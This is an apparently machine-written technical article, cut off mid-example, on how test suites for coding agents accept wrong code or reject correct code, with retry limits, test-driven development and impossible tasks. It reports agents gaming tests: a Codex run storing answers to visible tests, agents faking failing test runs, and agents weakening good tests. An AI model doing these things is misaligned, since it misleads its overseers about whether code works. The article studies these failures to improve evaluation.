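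For tests, this rule requires running the whole suite every time. A test tool that stops at the first failure always reports one failure, so the count can't fall until everything passes. The count can also miss progress, because a real improvement to a difficult algorithm may not fix any test by itself. Rejecting every repair that doesn't lower the count would also rule out larger changes that temporarily break something.

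Arimbur's results include two runs that a strict stopping rule based on error type would have ended too soon. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 3.1 8B produced three assertion errors in a row and then a correct program. On another, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to an assertion error and back to a type error before it passed. Error type alone is too coarse a signal, so a loop should also compare the failing tests and the actual values.

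Stopping rules can also cause failures. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row. In StaminaBench, that error stayed in the session and made every later request fail, including retries. With up to ten retries per request, this ended 13 of 20 runs with GLM-5 and 10 of 20 with Devstral 2. The agents may have been stuck anyway, but the lasting error removed any chance of recovery. A safer design closes the stalled session and uses the remaining budget to start a new one.

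## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject right code?

A test gate can accept wrong code (a false pass) or reject correct code (a false fail). Correct code here means code that does what the task description asks without breaking anything that already worked. A false pass stops the loop too early, and a false fail keeps it running too long.

Tests taken from real software often accept wrong code and reject right code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of open-source bug reports used to train coding agents. They counted a mistake only if they could reproduce it by running code. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters wrote 1,854 different patches (sets of code changes) that passed the tests. They confirmed that 26.1% of these patches were wrong and couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were. Of the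 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had at least one test that rejected a reasonable fix.

Language models made most of these judgments. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong, without seeing the verdicts. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the true rates could be somewhat lower.

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts one in ten wrong programs and never rejects a correct one. If a model writes correct code 90% of the time, about 1% of its passing programs are wrong. If it writes correct code only 20% of the time, about 29% are wrong.

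### Why more attempts don't help

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that weak tests limit a loop's accuracy however much it spends. Take a loop that makes a fresh start after every failure. On each attempt, the model has a chance p of writing a correct program that passes and a chance q of writing a wrong program that passes. The loop stops at the first pass of either kind, so after n attempts:

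```
chance of a correct program = p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)
chance of a false pass      = q / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)
```

Raising the number of attempts, n, increases the loop's chances of returning a correct program and of returning a wrong one in the same proportion. If each attempt has probability p of producing a correct program that passes the tests and probability q of producing a wrong one that passes, the share of passing programs that are correct is p / (p + q) for any n. The loop's accuracy on that task can't exceed this share. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the limit is 75%, so a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will beat the loop however many attempts the loop is allowed.

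To measure the highest accuracy that repeated attempts can reach, Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs and the much larger EvalPlus suites as held-out tests. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but a suite that accepts one in ten wrong programs would produce a similar trend even without that difference, because weaker models write more wrong programs.

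Most of the wrong code that passed was written for tasks with poor tests. In one HumanEval exercise, the function should return only the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B also turned every number into a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained no fractions.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored each run, giving 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty for a false pass that they varied from 0 to 8 points. The score ignored compute. With a four-point penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across their results, the best limit was often below ten. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero, because running the model lost more points than it gained. But Code Llama's share of false passes rose slowly with further attempts, so its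 best limit was much higher when the penalty was small.

### A worked example

Even if computing were free, there would be a best limit on the number of attempts, because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most of the programs that pass the tests can be wrong.

Suppose 80% of tasks are easy. On those, each attempt has a 0.70 chance of producing correct code and a 0.05 chance of a false pass. On the other 20%, the chances are 0.02 and 0.10. A correct program scores 1 and a false pass scores −2.

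| Attempt | Easy tasks still open | Hard tasks still open | Solved correctly | False passes | Net gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 56.4% | 6.0% | +0.444 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% | +0.088 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 15.5% | 3.8% | 1.8% | +0.002 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% | −0.017 |

All percentages are shares of the original set of tasks. The net gain of the first attempt is 0.564 − 2 × 0.060 = 0.444, and the other rows use the same formula. A limit of three attempts gives the highest total gain, 0.534. The third attempt adds little, so any real computing cost would lower the best limit to two.

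With no limit on attempts, every task would eventually pass, but 22% of the programs would be wrong and the total gain would fall to 0.34. That is less than the gain from stopping after one attempt.

If accepting a wrong program does twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, an attempt is worth making only if more than two thirds of the programs it gets past the tests are correct. That share is 90% on the first attempt, 68% on the third and 45% on the fourth, so the fourth attempt is not worth making. This would still be true if the harm and the good were equal, which would lower the threshold to one half.

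### Passing the parts and failing the whole

HumanEval programs are a few lines long. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured the same problem in programs that agents build from scratch. Its 30 systems programming tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines.

Each task comes with a written specification and two test suites. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test checks all three in one query. The agent can read in the specification that people will combine features this way, and the reference solution passes both suites.

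Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, for about 2,000 runs. They tried three outer loops that gave each agent its earlier code to improve. The first continued a single line of revisions, the second did the same but kept the version with the best visible score, and the third branched out from the most promising version.

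Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests but far lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code's visible score was 43 to 48 percentage points higher than its held-out score with every version of the outer loop. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but did worse on the held-out tests.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so some small programs still had large gaps.

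The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and with two of the three outer loops it grew late in the search. The largest gaps often widened too. Similarly, in an earlier study by the same group on speeding up GPU code, the share of tasks where the code ran faster on the visible benchmark but not in a full workload rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds to 57.8% after 100.

Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the agents tests that combined features. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

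### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which usually means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Some of the programs clearly fit that definition. In one C compiler run, Codex produced a program that relied on stored answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer loop chose the later program because it had the higher visible score, so the selection rule was at fault as well as the agent.

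Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. Programs failed much more often because their features worked separately but didn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

An agent that tried honestly but lacked the skill would leave the same gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. This would explain why stronger models have smaller gaps, and why the gap hardly changed on some tasks after the agents could see combined tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute the latter result to the difficulty of the combinations.

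The C compiler from Carlini's project also failed held-out tests in a way that is hard to call a hack. Its developers never used SpecBench, and it passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs, so it didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

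"False-pass gap" would be a more accurate name for the difference between the two suites' scores, with "reward hacking" kept for programs that avoid the task. Shortcuts and lack of ability can both cause the gap, but they need different remedies. Banning shortcuts won't help an agent that can't design a database, and a stronger model may still take a shortcut. The broader use of "reward hacking" has some justification, because a developer who relies on the visible score gets a broken program in either case, and a loop that selects for that score will favour shortcuts whether or not they are deliberate. A gap of zero doesn't prove quality, since a program that fails every test in both suites also has one.

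### Tests that reject correct code

False fails are harder to prove than false passes. A single failing input can show that an accepted program is wrong, but a rejected program might be wrong too, so someone has to check it against the task description.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests, which require details that the task description doesn't include. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and the tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged a task only when both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

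It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In one flagged task, a web form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the form also returns the exact text "0-0-0". In another, the issue is a request for the code checker pylint to keep its data in the user's standard data folder, but the test passes only if pylint uses the cache folder. None of the 30 best published agent submissions solved that task.

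Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests. Each loosened suite still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference fix and the patches that had passed before. They reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test will let more patches pass, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, mostly on five tasks. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct. For example, the loosened pylint test would also accept some unsuitable folders.

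Human reviews also found many false fails. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, counting tests that are too weak as well as those that are too strict.

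A much lower estimate comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found acceptable patches for only 1 of 27 issues. That sample is small, and a maintainer can reject a patch that works. The OpenAI audit of Verified, by contrast, covered only tasks that were hard for o3, where bad tests are more likely.

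### What false fails do to a retry budget

Stroebl and colleagues assumed that tests never reject correct code. They thought such rejections mattered less than accepting wrong code, because the loop can try again, and they were unsure whether any real tests reject every correct program. The tests for the pylint task come close to this.

A false fail also makes false passes more likely, because every unnecessary retry is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Take the easy tasks from the worked example, with a limit of five attempts. With the original tests, the loop averages 1.3 attempts, and 93% of the passing programs are correct. Suppose one test requires an unstated detail that only a tenth of the correct programs happen to include. With the same model, the chance of passing with correct code drops from 0.70 to 0.07 per attempt, while the chance of a false pass stays at 0.05. The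 loop then averages 3.9 attempts, and on 53% of the tasks no program passes within the limit. Only 58% of the passing programs are correct.

This calculation assumes that the model starts fresh on each attempt and never learns the missing detail. Repair can do much better, because the error output may include that detail. If an import error mentions `get_annotation`, the model can see which name to use, and the false fail wastes one attempt. SWE-bench agents don't see the tests, so they can't recover this way. A test that contradicts the task description or another test is worse for a repair loop. The model then has to break correct code to pass, or use up the budget trying to satisfy both.

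Repeated failure is a reason to suspect the test as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues had the Qwen model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. If several fresh attempts fail the same assertion, it makes sense to check that assertion against the task description before running more.

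Fixing the task description may be the easiest repair. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a task's description, the number of successful attempts rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number from zero to seven. But only 184 of 588 such repairs met the team's standards, which included not giving away the solution.

### Making the tests stronger

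In the worked example, halving both of the tests' false-pass rates would raise the value of three attempts from 0.534 to 0.658, a level that more attempts alone could not reach.

Mutation testing, the last stage of LLMLOOP, finds weaknesses in a test suite by adding small errors to the program and checking whether the tests catch them. The program must already be correct, or new tests written at this stage may treat its bugs as correct behavior. Some of these changes don't affect what the program does, so no test should reject them.

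In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, then wrote tests to reject them. On 251 of the 500 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before, at a cost of about $5 for each of those tasks. The top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

Stricter tests can also reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference fix. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent's tests rejected 88.57% of wrong patches, the most of any agent, but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones.

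Added tests don't catch everything either. Zhang and colleagues turned their examples of wrong behaviour into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes in a sample of later patches.

In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should always hold, instead of listing inputs and answers, and a tool checks the rule on hundreds of generated inputs. For a median function, one rule is that at least half the numbers must be no larger than the result and at least half no smaller. This rule would quickly expose a program that returns the mean of the whole list when its length is even. It would miss a program that returns the upper of the two middle numbers. Catching that error requires a second rule, such as that reversing the sign of every number reverses the sign of the median.

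A loose rule accepts wrong programs, as a short list of examples does, and a carelessly written rule can reject correct ones. For example, if the tool generates an empty list and the task doesn't define the median of one, a program that crashes on it may still be correct. Decimal rounding can also make a correct program break a rule that is mathematically true.

### Held-out tests and review

A team can use held-out tests to estimate how often the loop accepts wrong code, though these tests can't help the model repair it. The team runs the loop on a sample of tasks, checks every passing program against the held-out tests, and uses the share that fails as an estimate of the false-pass rate. SpecBench shows that held-out tests are more informative if they use the program differently from the visible tests. More tests of the same kind are likely to miss the same errors.

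If the loop retries until the held-out tests pass, or uses them to choose between programs, those tests become part of the test gate and can produce false passes too. Held-out tests can also be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks because the extended tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests, regardless of which model wrote it, mostly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

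Human reviewers can catch problems that no test covers. In the METR study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others worked and were just poorly written, so the figure doesn't measure how often tests accept wrong code.

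The adjustment was large. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so review also rejects some acceptable code. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

Reviewing every passing program uses up much of the time that the loop saves. A team that can review only some of them should start with those that passed on later attempts. In the worked example, nine in ten of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with fewer than half of those that pass on the fourth.

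## Who should write the tests, and does writing them first help an agent?

Good tests from an outside source help a model write code, as TGen showed on short exercises. That doesn't mean telling an agent to write its own tests first will help, because those tests contain only the agent's own reading of the task, while outside tests can supply information it lacks.

### What tests from outside are worth

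Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, measured how far supplied tests help with real bug reports. Their system divides the work between four sub-agents, each a model with its own prompt and a few tools:

- Generate Tests writes tests that reproduce the bug, if no person has supplied any.
- Explore Files reads the project and the failing tests, then proposes a patch. It can't edit files or run commands.
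- Revise Patch corrects a patch that doesn't fit the files it is meant to change.
- Debug One takes a single failing test, steps through it in a debugger and writes a report on the cause.

The software applies each patch and runs the tests. If some fail, Explore Files receives the debugging reports and every earlier patch, then writes a new patch against the original code so that faulty edits don't pile up. No sub-agent may change the tests during this process. If no patch passes every test after ten rounds, the system returns the one that passes the most bug tests without breaking anything that worked before.

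On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the patches, and either people or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests.

| Who wrote the tests | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| People, with no debugging sub-agent | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | $4.12 |

The gap between 94.3% and 68.0% overstates the value of human tests. Those tests were the benchmark's own grading tests, which agents normally never see, so the 94.3% measures how often agents passed tests they had been given, and it counts every false pass as a success. The tests also reveal unstated requirements, such as the function name `get_annotation`. Three engineers searched 800 runs for patches that cheated and found only seven, but that search would have missed wrong patches that didn't cheat. Another 45 of the 500 tasks wouldn't run on the team's system, and counting them all as failures would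 lower the 94.3% to about 86%.

The runs with model-written tests give better evidence because the grading tests stayed hidden. Han and colleagues call a generated test successful if it fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. The system solved 93.3% of the tasks where every generated test was successful. They conclude that GPT-5 can already pass good tests and that the remaining difficulty is writing them. Bugs that are easy to test are probably also easy to fix, which would inflate the 93.3%. Still, the result suggests that a correct test is useful no matter who wrote it.

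### The Thoughtworks trial

Böckeler's trial in *TDD inside the agent loop*, part of a series by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, covered the fully automatic arrangement, in which the agent writes both the tests and the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built three small Python programs from scratch: a checker for appointment codes, a four-stage report generator and a loyalty points system. It was told to follow test-driven development (TDD) in only some of the runs. In every run it had to write tests that ran at least 80% of the code, so the trial examined the effect of the TDD instructions rather than the effect of having tests.

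Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without knowing which instructions had produced them. On the small task, both programs written without TDD ranked above both TDD programs. The medium task had three rounds, and a program written without TDD ranked first in the first two. For the third, Böckeler strengthened the TDD instructions on design and refactoring. One TDD program then ranked first, and another from the same prompt ranked last. On the largest task, the programs written without TDD ranked first and last. Tests from the TDD and non-TDD runs caught planted errors about equally well.

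The whole trial compared only ten programs written with TDD and six written without it, because the three medium rounds reused the same two non-TDD programs. Opus, the judge, ranked the reused program with 75 tests above the one with 107 in the first round, then reversed that order in the next two, although neither program had changed. Opus had also devised its own scoring criteria, so a difference of one place in its rankings means little.

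The agents didn't follow TDD perfectly either. Some skipped or faked the failing test run, or wrote more code than the current test required. The trial therefore measures the effect of telling agents to use TDD, and following it strictly might have produced better or worse results.

The difference in token use was much clearer.

| Task | Average tokens without TDD | With TDD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
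| Small | 119,815 | 1,018,245 | 8.5 |
| Medium | 736,486 | 2,181,105 | 3.0 |
| Larger | 253,621 | 1,239,408 | 4.9 |

These ratios overstate the extra cost because the counts include the conversation that an agent resends at every turn, which providers usually store and charge less to reread. The TDD runs took 55 to 117 turns, compared with 10 to 31 for the others, so their counts included far more of this cheaper text. Böckeler didn't record how much, so the true cost ratio is unknown.

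The extra tokens may come more from TDD's small steps than from writing tests first. In two further runs on the medium task, Sonnet wrote tests first but didn't go through the cycle one test at a time. Those runs averaged about 444,000 tokens, fewer than the runs with no TDD instruction, and Opus ranked them second and fifth out of six.

Opus also read the session records to look for a reason behind its rankings, this time knowing which run was which. In the runs without TDD, the agent had planned the whole design before writing anything. With TDD, it tended to keep whatever structure the first test had led to, and it left out any behaviour it hadn't thought to test. These differences could plausibly explain the rankings, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

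### Larger experiments

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a clear benefit from a test-first agent in *TDD-Agent*. The agent reads the project, writes tests for a missing function, writes the function, and then revises both for up to ten rounds. They tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects and graded the results with the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it solved 90.8%, against 84.2% for mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose agent. With GPT-5-mini the scores were 78.2% and 61.3%.

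They also ran reduced versions of the system, which help to locate the gain.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, one round | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Tests, then code, one round | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| No tests, code revised | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, only the code revised | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, both revised | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

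Writing tests before the code added only 1.5 to 2.9 points in a single round. The effect was similar on 224 LeetCode problems, where removing the request for tests from the prompt lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Most of the benefit came from revising the tests and code together. No version wrote the code first and the tests second with the same freedom to revise, so the experiment doesn't show that the order matters. With GPT-5-mini, even the version with no tests beat mini-SWE-agent by seven points, so part of the headline gain didn't come from testing.

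*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested whether instructing an agent to use test-driven development (TDD) improved its results on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent, running a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, solved 31% of the tasks with or without the instruction. With the instruction, the share of previously passing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. When the agent also received a list linking each source file to the tests that might be affected, that share fell to 1.8%.

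The rise to 9.9% is less alarming than it looks, because 683 of the 799 failures came from four patches that broke every test they could. For two of those four tasks, the agent without the instruction had submitted no patch. In each of the three versions, 25 or 26 patches broke at least one test. The list of tests is still easy to provide, and it gives the agent facts about the project instead of a procedure to follow.

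Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They first examined how six models behaved on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when free to choose whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers then reran four of the six models with prompts that discouraged writing tests if the model had often done so and encouraged it if the model seldom had.

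The prompts changed whether the agent wrote test files on 37% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. This is good evidence that new test files make little difference on this benchmark, whose projects already have test suites the agent can run. But the researchers identified tests by file name, so an agent could still check its work with a script that had a different kind of name.

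*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-Coder-30B on the same 500 tasks with eight different sets of instructions. One required strict TDD, allowing production code only to make a failing test pass. Others called for root-cause analysis, defensive programming or wide reading before any edit, and one was a plain control. The model solved 305 of the tasks in at least one of the eight runs. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the eight sets, so it doesn't show whether TDD beat the control.

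Its results do suggest that using a variety of approaches is worthwhile. Based on the published percentages, eight attempts with the ordinary prompt solved about 239 tasks between them, although the two sets of runs had different budgets. In practice, the loop would still need a way to identify which of the eight patches was right.

### How well agents test a specification

Two benchmarks from October 2026 examine the tests themselves. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), agents wrote complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. For each program, the agent saw only a detailed specification, typically over 5,000 words long. The researchers then ran the agent's tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of the program, each designed to break a single requirement.

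| Model | Tests that accept the correct program | Faulty versions caught | Reference tests its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best models' tests were nearly all valid, but they missed about half of the faults. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 tried two and caught it. Giving Sol the correct program to run raised its catch rate only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could use the program to check the correct output for any input, but it still had to choose inputs that would expose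 the fault.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Their comparison is stricter for the tests than for the programs, because the researchers deliberately made faults that were hard to notice. In a typical reference suite of 679 tests, 73% of the faults are each caught by only one test. Opus 5's 45% miss rate therefore doesn't mean it would miss 45% of ordinary bugs. But the specifications were also unusually helpful. When Sol worked from the developers' own documentation instead, its catch rate on 30 programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

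*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' checks reject correct code and how often they miss a fault, using 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each agent received one written requirement, the project and a working implementation, and had to write checks that would accept any program meeting the requirement and reject any program breaking it. The researchers ran the checks on the correct implementation, a faulty one, and alternatives that differed only where the requirement allowed.

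No agent got all of these verdicts right on more than 63% of the tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol caught the fault on 82% of tasks but rejected an acceptable program on 23%. Claude Code with Opus 5 caught the fault on 65% and rejected an acceptable program on 21%. Most of the false rejections came from checks for details that were in the implementation the agent had seen but not in the requirement.

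The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks and showed each agent the faulty implementation instead of the correct one. The agents had instructions to follow the written requirement, not the code.

| Agent | All verdicts right after seeing correct code | After seeing faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 52% | 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 28% |
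| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% |

The best argument for writing tests before code is that an agent testing code it has just written risks copying the code's mistakes into the tests. An agent that writes the tests first has no code to copy mistakes from. Zhong and colleagues didn't try hiding the implementation, so the size of this benefit remains unknown.

### When one mistake is in both the test and the code

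Writing the test first doesn't help if the mistake is in the agent's understanding of the task. Suppose an agent thinks that the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle values. It writes this test:

```python
from median import median

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
```

It runs the test, which fails because `median.py` doesn't exist. It then writes the function:

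```python
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

The test now passes, but the program is wrong, even though the agent followed the red and green steps exactly. A correct program would return 2.5 and fail the test. In this shared-error problem, a single misunderstanding shapes both the test and the code, so a passing test is no evidence that either is right.

Similarly, one TDD run in Böckeler's trial produced a report whose total row added a count of employees to sums of money, and one of the run's tests required that wrong total. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their agent's failures, where the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. In less than 10% of failures, the agent had damaged correct code to satisfy a bad test or thrown out a good test to suit bad code.

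A different model might not make the same mistake, but it is only a partial safeguard. In *TDFlow*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests for GPT-5, and many were still invalid. Agreement among several candidate programs can also mislead because, as Liang and colleagues note, the candidates may share a misconception.

The first failing run gives little protection either. Any test in the example file would have failed, even one that asserts nothing, because the import failed before Python reached the assertion. A more careful agent could first create a `median` function that returns nothing. The test would then fail with `assert None == 3`, which at least shows that the assertion runs and can fail. But noticing that the 3 should be 2.5 still requires knowing what a median is.

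A loop can automate part of this check. Mohsin and colleagues ran each agent-written test twice, once on the patched code and once with the patch removed. A test that passed both times did not detect the bug, so it did not count as evidence for the patch. Using these results to choose between attempts and decide when to stop, they solved 264 of the 500 tasks. Eight ordinary attempts solved 234 and took about twice as many steps. When the researchers left out the run on the unpatched code, the total fell to 237, so the comparison accounted for most of the gain. The comparison catches irrelevant tests but not errors shared by the test and the code. The wrong median test, for example, fails without the function and passes with it, just as a good test would.

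Many agent-written tests don't state an expected result. The median test that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote in the same study contained no assertions, and Chen, Peng and colleagues found that agents' test files contained more statements printing values than assertions. Printed values help an agent see what its code does, but a test gate can't use them to reject a wrong answer. After Mohsin and colleagues trained the model by rewarding tests that rejected known wrong patches, its typical test had 11 assertions. Its tests also rejected 87% of wrong patches, up from 70%, and accepted 80% of correct ones, up from 68%.

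### Fixed tests and tests the agent can revise

When an agent writes its own tests, the loop's designer must decide whether the agent may change them later. *TDFlow* doesn't allow changes, so a wrong test stays wrong for all ten rounds. Han and colleagues think this is the main reason the system does worse than other leading systems when it writes its own tests. With generated tests, the repair stage alone also cost $2.83 per task, nearly three times as much as with human-written ones, probably because the system kept trying to satisfy tests that didn't reproduce the bug.

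In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, letting the agent revise the tests raised the score by 8 points with GPT-5-mini, 11 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 with Qwen. With GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, the agent scored slightly higher when it reread and revised the code without tests than when it used tests it could not revise. Over the rounds, the generated tests accepted the correct implementation more often and caught more planted errors. *REAgent* (2026), a system for fixing reported bugs, also produced more accurate tests with more iterations.

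When a test fails, either the test or the code could be at fault, and the agent may change the wrong one. The agents in *SpecGuardBench* didn't judge each case separately. When their checks rejected the faulty implementation they had been shown, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed the checks, and their detection rates fell from 66% to 33% and from 75% to 44%, respectively. Agents like these would tend to weaken good tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the code. They still caught most faults, but their checks also rejected the correct implementation on 29% and 41% of the tasks, respectively, so agents like these would tend to keep bad tests.

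Whether the agent should be allowed to change a test depends on who decided the expected result. If a person did, the test contains information the agent may not have, so the loop should keep it unchanged. If the agent guessed the result, locking the test only preserves the guess, so the agent should be free to correct it. The final check then has to come from tests the agent didn't write.

A person doesn't have to write test code for this to work. Böckeler has recently tried a method called Approved Scenarios, in which a purpose-built tool shows example cases and their results in a readable form. A person checks each result and freezes it. If a later change to the program alters a frozen result, the person has to approve the new one. For the median function, the person would read one line, with 4, 1, 3, 2 as the input and 3 as the answer, and notice the mistake before the agent builds on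 it.

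## Does an agent stop when the task cannot be completed?

Each attempt at a hard task has a small chance of success, but no attempt can succeed at a task that is impossible because the tests contradict the task description or the environment blocks the work, for example by denying the agent permission to change a file.

More attempts help only when a task is hard but possible. If a fresh start has a 5% chance of producing correct code, 20 of them have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. If the tests contradict the description, correct code can't pass, so p in Stroebl and colleagues' formula is zero and every pass is a false pass. If each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing wrong code that passes, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing it at least once. If a test is overspecified, more attempts may still help, because the error output may reveal the detail that the description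 left out.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible, since a stronger model might solve it. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, therefore settles whether each task is feasible before any agent tries it. For a blocked task, its designers must name the constraint and demonstrate a harmless way to stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a weaker criterion. It removes the tools that every successful run of a task used, which probably makes the task impossible, though those runs may have missed another solution.

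### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made existing coding tasks impossible by changing their tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy. For the median function, the two versions could look like this:

```python
# one-off
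assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3

# conflicting
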